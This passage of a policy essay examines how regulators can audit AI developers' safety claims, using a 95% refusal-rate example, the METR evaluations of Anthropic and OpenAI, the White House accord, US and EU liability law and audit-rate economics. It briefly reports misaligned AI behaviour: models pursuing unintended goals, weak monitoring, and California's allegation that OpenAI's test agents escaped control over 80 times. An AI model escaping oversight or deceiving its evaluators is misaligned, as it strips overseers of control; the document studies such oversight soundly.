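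The cluster of readings just below the limit is also a useful warning. If many developers report refusal rates of 95% or 96% and hardly any report 94%, the regulator should suspect that some of the figures are false, even if it doesn't yet know which.

AI auditors have far fewer potential clients, though. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year and 34 in the second, and each handled eight or nine of the plants in the study on average, so no single plant mattered much to an auditor. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, and an auditor that offends one may lose a large share of its future work. Assigning auditors by lot doesn't remove this pressure if the auditor also hopes to sell the developer consulting services.

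Back-checks at Gujarat's 20% rate would also be too rare. With six developers each audited once a year, there would be about one back-check a year, and about one year in four would have none. Repeating part of every audit would be better.

Back-checks and tying auditors' pay to accuracy both require something that a second person can measure. Another auditor can check a refusal rate by grading the same answers or asking new questions, but nobody can measure a model's risk of catastrophe afterwards to check a conclusion that it is low. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "verifying" or "auditing" the danger that humans lose control of AI, because companies don't make structured, standardised claims about it. This objection applies to much of what AI auditors now examine, though not to the 95% claim.

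Honest reports reduced pollution only because the regulator acted on violations. The researchers linked 8,627 inspections to 4,269 warnings and penalties, and the most severe penalties were orders to cut off a plant's electricity. A developer has little reason to improve its model if a bad audit has no consequences.

A regulator can't repeat the Gujarat experiment on six companies, because chance differences between them would hide the effect. China could repeat it on the hundreds of chatbots in its filing system, where providers now assess themselves. Some could receive randomly assigned auditors while the rest continued with self-assessment.

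### Levels of assurance

An audit can range from a week of reading documents to years inside a company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. At lower levels, the auditor relies more on what the company provides and mainly draws conclusions about one system. At higher levels, the auditor assumes less and examines the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions. The last column of the table below applies the levels to the running example.

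| Level | Access and confidence | Status in January 2026 | What the auditor might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | The best existing practice; recommended as a starting point for all advanced AI | Test version 4.2 and read the results that the developer supplies |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of the whole company | Recommended as a near-term goal for the leading developers | Search the test database itself and find the 93% result |
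| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and broader coverage than AAL-2 | Not yet feasible | Check independently that the database is complete |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible | Rule out hidden tests and secret routing to another model |

AAL-2 seems to be the lowest audit level useful for checking the 95% claim. An AAL-1 audit adds little to an API test if the developer chooses which internal results to supply. Even an AAL-2 audit could miss a developer that keeps two sets of records, so a regulator still needs to run its own tests from ordinary accounts.

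Brundage and colleagues say that payment by the audited company threatens auditors' independence, and they call for urgent work on alternatives. They also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and contracts to include standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They propose a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors. A nonprofit body with government-approved standards would oversee the auditors, as one does for financial auditors in the United States.

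This is sensible, but Gujarat's experience suggests that how auditors are paid is more urgent than most of the other safeguards. Its old system already had qualifications, certificates, limits on repeat audits and the threat of disqualification, yet 29% of readings were false. Some of the paper's contributors have a stake in the growth of AI auditing because they work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that assess AI companies.

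### METR at Anthropic

METR was once wary of the word "audit", explaining in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything. Its recent work comes much closer to auditing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

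Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. It compares the arrangement to bank examiners who work permanently inside a bank. The comparison somewhat overstates METR's independence, because bank examiners work for the regulator, and a bank can't redact what they tell it. Anthropic also says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

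METR's October review of an Anthropic risk report shows how non-public evidence can affect an audit, even when the auditors have much less access. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developer didn't intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the report. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

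The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to conclude that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Under the older terms that applied to this review, Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes after receiving Anthropic's comments.

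Redactions mattered more in the next publication, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff a little over eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment from Anthropic but had free use of its models.

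METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said competitors could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to judge whether 1.3, 2 or 3 is the most plausible figure.

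METR did have the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This protection is valuable because readers at least know what they are taking on trust, but it wouldn't be enough for a regulator. If an auditor found the 93% result and the developer redacted the number, the regulator would know something was wrong but lack the proof it needed to act.

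An auditor who can read both the public and private versions of a report can also spot claims that are true but misleading. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI had sped up its research by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. A developer would mislead readers in the same way if it reported a refusal rate above 95% when its own estimate was 95.1%, give or take two points.

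METR has also disagreed with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that part of an earlier risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. It published both its original review and one that accounted for planned corrections. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

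METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its August funding update, so it doesn't need Anthropic's money. But it does need access, which Anthropic grants voluntarily. An evaluator worried about losing access may soften its findings, just as one worried about losing fees might. METR's published disagreements suggest that this hasn't happened so far, but a legal right of access would be safer than relying on the evaluator to speak up and the company to tolerate criticism.

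### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

Four assessors are better than one because they can notice different problems and OpenAI would find it harder to influence all of them. But an agreed scope can leave gaps. If one assessor studies internal monitoring and another studies the model's inner workings, perhaps nobody checks the refusal rate. A delayed finding can also be useless for a product that changes every few weeks, so a regulator should receive findings immediately, even if the public has to wait.

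METR now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, which shows how few organisations can do this work. It can compare the two companies' practices, but a mistake in its methods could affect its conclusions about both. It also holds both competitors' secrets, which makes it an attractive target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March and probed its systems in May, when they tried and failed to reach internal data. It believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security.

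### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it calls for:

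1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers and receives the auditors' reports.

The accord creates no legal duties. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that it mentions possible future laws and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

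The companies later agreed on dates, which Stan lists. By 31 December each must form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have held a board committee meeting. The auditors will therefore start work before there are standards to audit against. The companies set no date for the auditors to finish, and the dated commitments don't include publishing the results.

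Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. An audit firm might assess controls it helped design, or accept a scope so narrow that a good report means little. Desai's criticism of the accord is fair, but her support for accreditation deserves more caution because she runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments. Rules written around established audit firms could bring them business and exclude smaller groups that understand the models better. Desai accepts that technical evaluators and traditional auditors each have skills the other lacks.

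The accord also sets no minimum refusal rate. Auditors assess whether a company's controls work, and a company could have an excellent system for measuring its refusal rate and still sell a model that refuses 93% of harmful requests. A regulator that wants these audits to cover the 95% claim would have to ask for that.

### Choosing, paying, rotating and checking auditors

A regulator could combine the lessons of Gujarat with the needs of a much smaller market as follows:

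1. The regulator keeps a public list of qualified auditors. Each discloses its funding and its contracts with developers, and passes a security inspection. Traditional audit firms and technical groups can apply together if neither has all the necessary skills.

2. The regulator draws an auditor for each developer by lot. It leaves out any auditor that has worked for that developer in the past two years or helped design its controls. This is stricter than the European Commission's rule for the experts it appoints. A developer can object to the result only for a stated conflict of interest or security problem.

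3. Developers pay a compulsory levy into a central fund, and the regulator pays the auditors from it. The fee has to cover the full cost of the work. If a team of six costs $3 million a year, auditing six developers costs $18 million, about a quarter of the commitments that METR raised in six months. An auditor can't sell other services to a developer during the audit or for two years afterwards.

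4. The regulator, not the developer, sets the scope. The auditor can see every run of the refusal test, choose whom to interview and follow up on unexpected findings. The developer can correct factual errors, but the regulator receives the first draft as well as the final report, both without redactions. The public version states which conclusions rest on redacted evidence.

5. A new auditor takes over every two or three years, after a short handover. Changing every year would waste much of what the team had learned about the company, while a longer term would give a lenient auditor more time to do damage. Gujarat already had a three-year limit under its old rules, so rotation can't replace the other steps.

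6. A second auditor, also drawn by lot, repeats part of every audit. For the refusal test, it regrades a random fifth of the 1,200 answers. To get an average 93% model past the limit, a dishonest auditor would have to record 12 harmful answers as refusals. The regraded sample would include at least one of them 93% of the time. One wrong grade may be an honest mistake, so it should lead to a regrading of all the answers and not to an immediate accusation.

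7. The regulator checks whether auditors really read the records. With the developer's help, it can plant 30 files with obvious faults. An auditor who reads a random tenth of all the files has a 96% chance of coming across at least one, while an auditor who reads nothing will report nothing. This catches lazy auditors but not those who collude with the developer, which knows where the planted files are. For those, the regulator can compare the audit with harmful answers that it has collected from ordinary accounts and told nobody about.

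8. Auditors earn more for accuracy where a second person can measure it. In Gujarat the most accurate half earned 50% more than the least accurate quarter. A developer could easily outbid a bonus of that size, so an auditor that knowingly files a false report should also lose its place on the list. If there are only five auditors, removing one means losing a fifth of the capacity, so the regulator should train replacements before it needs them.

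## Legal liability for false compliance claims

If an auditor finds the 93% result in the developer's test database, the regulator can reject the model and may also want to punish the developer for claiming 95%. Punishment requires more evidence, because a court has to distinguish a lie from a careless test or bad luck.

### What the regulator must prove

The developer must have made a statement specific enough to be false. American courts dismiss vague boasts as "puffery", reasoning that no sensible person relies on them. For example, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, accused SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had broken into, of misleading investors about its security. In July 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed the accusations about press releases, blog posts and podcasts in which the company had praised its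 commitment to security. He let the case continue over a page on the company's website that described particular password rules and access controls, which the SEC said employees knew the company wasn't following. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether that page was fraudulent.

By the same reasoning, a developer could probably be held liable for falsely claiming that "version 4.2 refuses at least 95% of these requests", but not for saying "we train our models to be safe". A developer's lawyers will prefer the vaguer sentence, so the regulator should prescribe the form of the claim.

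The evidence a regulator needs to prove a claim false depends on the claim's wording. If a developer says "Version 4.2 refused 95% of requests in our March test", the regulator can disprove it with the developer's own records. If the claim is "Version 4.2 refuses 95% of requests", the regulator has to test the model. It should repeat a failed test before accusing a developer of a false statement, because a model that meets the standard can fail once by chance. Suppose 100 developers claim 95%, of whom 90 are right and the other 10 have models that refuse only 93%. The 1,200-question test would reject 9 of the false claims and 4 or 5 of the true ones, so about a third of the rejected claims would be true. If the regulator tested the rejected models again with fresh questions, only about 3% of the claims that failed twice would be true.

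Laws on false compliance claims differ most in what they require the developer to have known. A developer whose records show 93% but who reports 95% is lying. A developer that tested mostly with obviously prohibited requests may have believed its figure, so the regulator would have to prove negligence by showing that a competent tester would have known better. A law that requires intent covers only the first case, and it can usually be enforced only if someone wrote down the true figure or is willing to testify.

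Private plaintiffs often also have to show that they relied on the statement and lost money, and few customers could trace a loss to the difference between 93% and 95%. Public enforcers generally don't need to prove reliance or loss, so they are much better placed to punish this kind of misreporting.

### An accuracy claim of 98%

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the US ban on deceptive business practices, alleged that independent testing had found the tool 53% accurate on general-purpose text, only slightly better than chance. According to the FTC, Workado said it had developed the tool with blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the underlying model worked well only on academic writing.

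The case fit the law easily because the claim was a number, and a test on text like the customers' own contradicted it. The FTC didn't have to prove that Workado meant to deceive anyone or that any customer lost money, only that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. The FTC also treats an objective claim as deceptive if the company lacks a reasonable basis for it, so a developer that claimed 95% without testing could be liable too.

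Workado agreed to the FTC's order without admitting the allegations, and the FTC made the order final in August 2025. Workado must have reliable evidence for any future claim about accuracy, keep that evidence, notify customers and report to the FTC. It paid no fine, because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. Breaking the order could cost Workado more than $50,000 per violation.

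Texas reached a similar settlement in September 2024 with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises hospital patients' records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which the state's attorney general considered probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing, paid no fine and agreed to disclose how it defines and calculates such figures. Supporting a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 independent summaries with no severe errors.

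Each settlement binds only the company that signed it. Workado's figure was also 45 percentage points too high, and a two-point gap would be much easier to defend.

### The laws compared

| Law | False statements covered | State of mind | Who enforces | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request | Intent or negligence | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
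| California, SB 53 | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or the developer's own safety framework | Good-faith, reasonable statements are exempt | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
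| US FTC Act | Claims likely to mislead reasonable customers | None required | FTC | Usually an order to stop; fines for breaking it |
| California's unfair-competition law | Claims likely to deceive the public | None required | State attorney general, some local prosecutors, and private plaintiffs who lost money | $2,500 per violation in public suits |
| US securities-fraud law | Material misstatements connected with buying or selling securities | Intent or recklessness; negligence for some SEC charges | SEC, federal prosecutors, investors | Damages and fines; up to 20 years in prison for individuals |

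### Europe

The maximum fine is €15 million or, for a developer with turnover above €500 million, 3% of turnover. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Negligence is enough for a fine, according to the European Commission. The same maximum applies to a developer that refuses access to its model, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. For other kinds of AI product, misleading a national authority carries a lower maximum of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*.

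Before the European Commission can fine a developer, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. In urgent cases, the Commission's Regulation 2026/1755 allows it to order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest covered by the Act, and a prima facie finding of an infringement (one that holds unless the developer rebuts it). A broken filter for biological weapons requests would probably be urgent enough, but a two-point shortfall in ordinary refusals might not be.

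The developer's reply must be correct, complete and not misleading. If the Commission closes a case based on false information, it can reopen the case.

If the developer gives the Commission the false 95% figure on 1 October 2026, the Commission has five years, until October 2031, to impose a fine. If the misconduct continues, the five years begin only when it ends. Any step in the Commission's investigation, such as a request for documents or an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the five years, but the total can't exceed ten, not counting time the case spends before the EU's Court of Justice. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it, and steps to enforce payment restart that period too. By 2031 nobody is likely to be running version 4.2, so the case could depend on whether someone kept its weights and test records.

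### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires AI companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The law defines these as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It therefore doesn't cover how often a model refuses requests, unless the framework promises a certain rate or the requests concern something like biological weapons.

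A developer can break SB 53 by lying about its framework or by failing to follow it. The Act exempts good-faith statements, but the penalty provision, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, lists failure to comply with the framework separately and mentions no such exemption for it. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and the National Law Review notes that the Act gives private parties no right to sue over noncompliance.

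California's older unfair-competition law covers far more claims. It allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53, with higher penalties for repeat offenders and a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

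### Investors and federal agencies

American securities law applies when a false claim could influence investors. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with falsely telling investors that the app completed more than 90% of purchases automatically. Prosecutors alleged that the true rate was effectively zero and that workers abroad completed the purchases manually.

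The rules are stricter for companies that sell shares to the public. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes a registration statement that Anthropic filed for a share sale. If such a document contains a false statement important enough to affect a reasonable investor's decision, investors can generally recover losses from the company without proving that it knew the statement was false. A refusal rate of that importance would therefore be riskier for the developer in a prospectus than in a blog post.

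Knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement to a federal agency is also a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison. A developer therefore may not knowingly give the US testers a false result, even though the tests are voluntary.

### Federal pre-emption

Congress could override the state laws. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, proposed suspending state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft in September would override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In mid-November a comprehensive AI bill was still before Congress despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*,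 2026). President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. SB 53 therefore remains in force, though a developer might reasonably doubt that it will last.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" risk for cybersecurity under its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards that the framework required at that risk level against behaviour such as deception or sabotaging safety research.

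OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed the model lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and its internal experts' judgment. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, answered that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him (Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

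Clarifying a promise in the same week as the release that may have broken it is a weak defence, because a court would presumably ask what the published framework meant beforehand. OpenAI's second argument is harder to answer. The company admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so even if everybody agreed on the rule, nobody could be certain whether the model had crossed the threshold. A promise to add safeguards above a stated score on a named test would have avoided both disputes.

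The attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't comment on investigations, even to confirm or deny one. No penalty or ruling over the release appears to have followed by early December 2026.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over that summer's attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws but not SB 53. One possible reason is that the older laws cover statements and conduct that SB 53 doesn't.

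California alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but failed to follow its own policies and overlooked signs that its AI agents had escaped. OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Barmann, an OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that the company takes it seriously.

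OpenAI's claims that it monitored its tests and ran them in secure environments are more specific than a promise to care about safety, but less specific than a percentage. OpenAI can argue that it did monitor the tests and that monitoring sometimes fails. California will probably need internal documents to show that the company knew its assurances were wrong, or at least that the assurances were misleading to the public.

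Getting those documents has been difficult. California's attorney general served a subpoena in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state says that OpenAI has answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. No court has ruled on these allegations. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June, alleging among other things that the company falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe (Fortune, 2026).

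### New York City's law on hiring software

A precise duty achieves little without enforcement. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers employers that use software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An independent auditor must have checked the software for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the software. The city can fine employers up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one.

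In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, which applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Each employer decides for itself whether its software does. An employer with an embarrassing audit can therefore conclude that the law doesn't apply and publish nothing, and outsiders can't distinguish it from an employer that uses no such software.

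In December 2025 the Office of the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The responsible department had received only two complaints between July 2023 and June 2025. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The state auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

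Waiting for complaints was always likely to fail, because applicants rarely know that software rejected them. Chatbot users who receive harmful help have little reason to complain, and nobody can tell from one conversation whether the refusal rate is 93% or 95%. An AI regulator therefore has to look for violations itself. It should also decide which products the rules cover, so that a developer can't quietly exempt itself.

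### Employees who speak up

An employee who comes forward can reveal things that tests and auditors would probably miss, such as a manager's order to report last month's figure, a cheaper model that answers customers only at night, or a test run deleted from the records.

SB 53 bans retaliation against employees who report safety concerns or violations. Large developers must also tell staff about their rights, provide an anonymous reporting channel and update the person who made a report (Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025)). The protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing serious safety risks, so an engineer who runs the servers and notices the cheaper model may not qualify. The report must concern a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act. An employee who wins in court can recover attorneys' fees, but relief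 is otherwise limited to injunctions, according to Regulatory Oversight (2025). A judge could order the company to rehire a dismissed researcher, but SB 53 itself doesn't provide compensation for lost pay. California's general whistleblower law allows damages, though it mainly covers reports of suspected lawbreaking.

In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office accepts anonymous reports. Neither EU law nor SB 53 provides for rewards. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money collected if their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. Under the False Claims Act, a US law against defrauding the government, whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and usually keep 15% to 30% of what it recovers. Suppose a federal agency paid $10 million for the chatbot because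 of the false 95% figure. If a court treated the whole price as the loss and tripled it, as the law provides, the whistleblower could receive between $4.5 million and $9 million. Rewards that large may persuade someone to risk a well-paid career, but they may also attract weak accusations, so the regulator should treat a tip as a reason to test and not as proof.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

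On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". "OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks" (Associated Press, October 2026) reports that the company said an investigation had found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

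The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while raising a legitimate concern. Either way, colleagues who saw the news may well hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions, which would make any audit at the company less reliable.

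The case also points to a gap in SB 53. The law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or certain colleagues, but it doesn't list outside evaluators. A regulator that relies on auditors should want that protection extended to anyone who gives an approved auditor truthful information within the scope of the audit. The scope should be in writing so that employees know what they may say.

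### Would developers claim less and test less?

The main objection to punishing false claims is that it discourages honest work. A developer can lower its risk of liability by promising nothing and by never running a refusal test, which leaves it no 93% result to hide. The danger seems greatest under SB 53 because, as Ifrah Law's *New Laws for AI Developers* points out, developers write the plan that the state then holds them to. After the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex, a cautious lawyer would advise any developer to make its framework vaguer.

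Candour about risk can also expose developers to lawsuits, because plaintiffs can quote it as evidence. In November 2026 four advocacy groups, including Irreplaceable Education Fund, sued five developers under California's unfair-competition law over the dangers of their technology. They quoted the chief executives' public warnings and Anthropic's statement to investors that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

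The objection is convincing for voluntary promises. It is much weaker where the regulator requires a claim in a fixed form, as China does with its 95% refusal rate, because the developer then has to make the claim. Skipping tests isn't safe either if the law treats a claim without evidence as deceptive, as the FTC did with Workado. A negligence standard has a similar effect, because a developer that says it never checked its claim comes close to admitting negligence.

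OpenAI raised a different worry in 2025, when it urged California not to let a liability regime push startups out of the state (OpenAI (2025)). SB 53 largely addresses this through its revenue threshold. A year later OpenAI asked California to go further and require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during development. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect established companies from smaller competitors but might also be necessary. OpenAI's request suggests that at least one large developer would accept more duties.

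An AI regulator could follow American environmental law and reduce penalties for developers that test diligently and report their own false claims. Under a policy that dates from 1995, the Environmental Protection Agency waives most of the penalty for companies that find a violation through their own audits, report it within 21 days and normally fix it within 60. They may still have to give up any money they saved by breaking the rules. Under a similar policy for AI, a developer that retested version 4.2, got 93% and reported it within three weeks would have to correct its claim and improve the model, but would pay little or no fine. If the regulator or an employee exposed the figure first, the developer would face the full fine.

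## Setting audit rates and penalties, and combining the checks

A developer that has measured 93% and is tempted to claim 95% will weigh the fine against its chance of ever having to pay it. Let G be its gain from the misreport, a the audit rate (the probability that the regulator audits the claim), d the detection probability (the probability that an audit exposes the misreport) and F the fine. A developer that lies gains G and expects to pay a × d × F, so honesty is at least as profitable if

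a × d × F ≥ G

Suppose that claiming 95% for the 93% model gains the developer €100 million, and that the fine is €600 million, the European maximum of 3% for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. The detection probability depends on how many check questions the audit contains. The table uses the earlier figures for a developer that alters 24 of 1,200 answers:

| Check questions in the audit | Detection probability | Audit rate needed |
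|---|---|---|
| 5 chosen at random | 10% | None is high enough |
| 50 chosen at random | 64% | 26% |
| 150 chosen at random | 95% | 18% |
| 5 known failures | 80% | 21% |
| 10 known failures | 97% | 17% |

With a detection probability of 10%, a lying developer expects to pay only €60 million even if the regulator audits every claim, which is less than it gains by lying. At 64%, each audit costs a lying developer €384 million on average, so auditing about 26% of claims is enough to remove the expected profit from lying. Even if audits caught every lie, the regulator would have to audit about 17% of claims, because the fine is only six times the gain.

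The gain from lying is the difference between what the developer makes by lying and what it would make from its best honest option, which may be something other than leaving the market. If the developer could bring its model up to 95% for €40 million, including the sales it loses in the meantime, lying would gain it only €40 million, and an audit rate of about 10% would be enough. Retesting improved models quickly reduces those lost sales, so a regulator that does this needs fewer audits.

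The condition also holds only if the regulator never fines an honest developer. If an audit of an honest developer leads to a fine with probability f, honesty has an expected cost too, and the condition becomes a × (d − f) × F ≥ G. With f at 5%, the required audit rate rises from 26% to 28%, and an honest developer has an expected loss of more than €8 million per claim. This is another reason to repeat a failed test before imposing a fine.

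### Costly verification

Weighing the gain from an offence against the expected punishment goes back to the economist Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime. The theory of when to pay for an audit starts with *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979). In one version of Townsend's model, a firm borrows money for a project, and only the firm knows how much the project earned unless the investor pays for an audit. If audits can't be random, the best contract looks like an ordinary loan. The firm pays a fixed sum, and the investor audits it only if it says it can't pay.

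The investor audits the firm when it reports low earnings, because the firm gains by understating them. A developer gains by overstating its compliance level, so a regulator should audit developers that report a level high enough for approval. It does not need to audit a developer that reports 93% and accepts rejection.

Townsend then showed that random audits can do better than auditing every claim of low earnings. If the investor audits every such claim and takes everything from a firm that lied, a successful firm strictly prefers to tell the truth. The investor can therefore skip some audits without tempting the firm to lie, and both sides can share the savings. If there were no limit to how much a punishment could hurt, the audit rate could fall almost to zero, but it could not reach zero, because a firm that faces no audits has no reason to be honest. Real fines are limited, so the running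 example needs an audit rate of at least 17% even if the audits are perfect.

### A threshold between honesty and lying

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, extend this approach to many people or companies who report to one authority. Each has a true type, such as an income bracket or a compliance level, and each report k earns a payment pay(k). The authority announces an audit probability pₖ for each report and collects a penalty pen(k) from anyone it catches in a false one. The expected payoff from falsely reporting k is

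pay(k) − pₖ × pen(k)

This payoff doesn't depend on the liar's true type, so the best lie is the same for everyone. Those whose honest payment exceeds the payoff from that lie tell the truth, and those with a lower honest payment lie. Das and colleagues call this a threshold structure.

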